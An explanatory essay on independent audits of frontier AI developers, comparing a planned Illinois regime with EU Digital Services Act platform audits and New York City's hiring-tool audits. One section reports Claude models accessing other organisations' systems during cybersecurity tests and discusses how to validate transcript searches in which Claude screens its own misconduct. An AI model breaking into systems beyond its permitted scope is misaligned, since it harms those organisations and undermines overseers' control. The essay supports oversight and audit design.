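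The last promise would take the most work to check and is probably the most important. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes safeguards that include the security of model weights, reviews of code changes, and sandboxing, which confines a model to an isolated environment. Each could become a control with its own test, like the two-approver rule. METR has already examined the argument Anthropic bases on some of these safeguards, and a compliance review could establish whether the safeguards are running as the company described.

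### The incident that the first search missed

One episode at Anthropic shows why a reader should ask how a list of incidents was compiled. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this fourth incident.

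Anthropic's staff, rather than METR, found the incident, but they might not have found it in August if they hadn't had to prepare for an outside review. This is a small piece of direct evidence that outside scrutiny makes a developer check its own records more carefully. Most of the evidence for that effect comes from other industries.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

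The wider search was a good response, but finding four known incidents is a weak test of how many others a search would miss. If it caught only half of all incidents, it would still have had a 6% chance of catching all four:

0.5^4 = 0.0625

The known cases may also be easier to find than unknown ones, because the people who designed the search knew what the known cases looked like. A reviewer could test the search better by planting, say, 50 realistic fake incidents of different kinds among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds. It would also be wise to have people or another company's model read a random sample of what Claude dismissed, because Claude was searching for its own misconduct.

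### Yearly audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The largest online platforms in Europe already undergo independent audits, as Illinois will require of AI developers. The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the platform meets duties that range from explaining why it removed a post to assessing and reducing "systemic risks", such as threats to elections. Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024.

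Each platform chooses its auditor. Meta and Google hired EY for the first round, and TikTok hired KPMG. X hired FTI Consulting, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, hired the AI audit firm Holistic AI. The Act limits the ties between them. An auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell it any for 12 months afterwards. Its fee can't depend on the result, and it can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Even so, a platform can drop a strict auditor after one year, as a developer in Illinois will be able to.

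Platform auditors have stronger rights of access than the Illinois Act gives its auditors. A platform must let its auditors see all relevant data and premises and must answer their spoken or written questions. An Illinois auditor has a right to "materials", which doesn't clearly include interviews.

The auditor grades each duty "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and gives an overall opinion. A single negative grade makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that failed one small duty gets the same overall opinion as one that failed most of its duties. Readers therefore learn more from the grades for individual duties. Under the Illinois test of "substantial" compliance, a company may instead get a favourable overall opinion despite some serious failures.

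Readers should also look for duties that the auditor did not grade. An auditor that can't reach a conclusion has to explain why. Some auditors in the first round reportedly declined to judge duties that the European Commission was already investigating. That is understandable, because an auditor doesn't want its grade to conflict with the regulator's finding a month later. But the report then lacks an independent view on the matters where the public most needs one. A summary that gives the share of duties a platform passed should count the ungraded ones separately, because otherwise each refusal to judge makes the platform's result look better.

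Critics have argued that the audits rely too heavily on the platforms' own reading of the law. For instance, the Act requires platforms to enforce their terms of use in a "diligent" and "proportionate" way but doesn't define either word. An auditor needs some benchmark, and the platform supplies its internal ones. Even a careful audit may then show only that the company met a standard it set for itself. The problem is worse for safety frameworks, because the company writes the commitments as well as the benchmarks.

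The European disclosure rules are better than those in Illinois in one important respect, because they let someone outside the company check whether it redacted too much. A platform can remove confidential information from the public version, but the Commission and the national regulator get the complete report, with the reasons for each removal. The public can wait longer, though, because the platform has up to three months after receiving the report to publish it, while Illinois allows 30 days.

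Part of that delay gives the platform time to respond. If the audit isn't fully positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has a month to adopt a written response that explains how it will carry them out or, if it won't, why not and what it will do instead. The platform publishes this response with the audit. Illinois doesn't require developers to respond to an auditor's recommendations, so a developer there could publish a critical report without addressing it.

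It is hard to tell how much the audits have changed the platforms' behaviour. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million over misleading "verified" badges, a poor advertising archive and restrictions on researchers. But it had opened that investigation in December 2023, before the first audits were due, so the audits can't have prompted it.

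A frontier developer's conduct is also harder to check from outside than a platform's. Anyone with an account can report an illegal post and see how the platform responds, but outsiders can't request access to the hypothetical developer's weights to test whether one approver is enough. Journalists and researchers can therefore find some of what a weak platform audit misses, while there may be nobody outside a frontier developer who can find what a weak audit of it misses.

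### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City started enforcing Local Law 144, its law on automated hiring tools, in July 2023. An employer that uses software to score or rank candidates must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year and must publish a summary. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

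For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool does that, so outsiders can't tell an employer that hasn't had a required audit from one that doesn't need an audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Letting employers decide also gives one with a bad result a reason to conclude that its tool was never covered.

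In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of New York City's enforcement of the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, and it received two between July 2023 and June 2025. Applicants often can't tell that software has scored them, so they don't know there is anything to complain about. Those who wanted to complain could have trouble reaching the department, because 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline never got there.

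The department had also looked at 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of the 17 may turn out to be lawful, but the gap is too wide to dismiss. As in the Gujarat experiment, checking the same evidence again showed how little the first review had caught. California's register of AI auditors will also depend on complaints, so its officials should expect to miss some cases too.

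A frontier developer would find it harder to go unnoticed this way. New York has many thousands of employers, but only a handful of companies are likely to meet the Illinois tests of computing power and revenue. Journalists would notice if one of them published no audit. The Illinois fines are also larger, at up to $1 million for a first violation. New York's fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, although each day of use counts as a separate violation.

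The weakness could still reappear with companies near the Illinois law's computing threshold. Revenue is often public, but the computing power used to train a model usually isn't, so a company could privately decide that its model falls just short of 10^26 operations and never disclose that it had done the calculation. Without waiting for a complaint, state officials could write each year to every AI company with more than $500 million in revenue and ask for the largest number of operations it has used to train a model and how it counted them.
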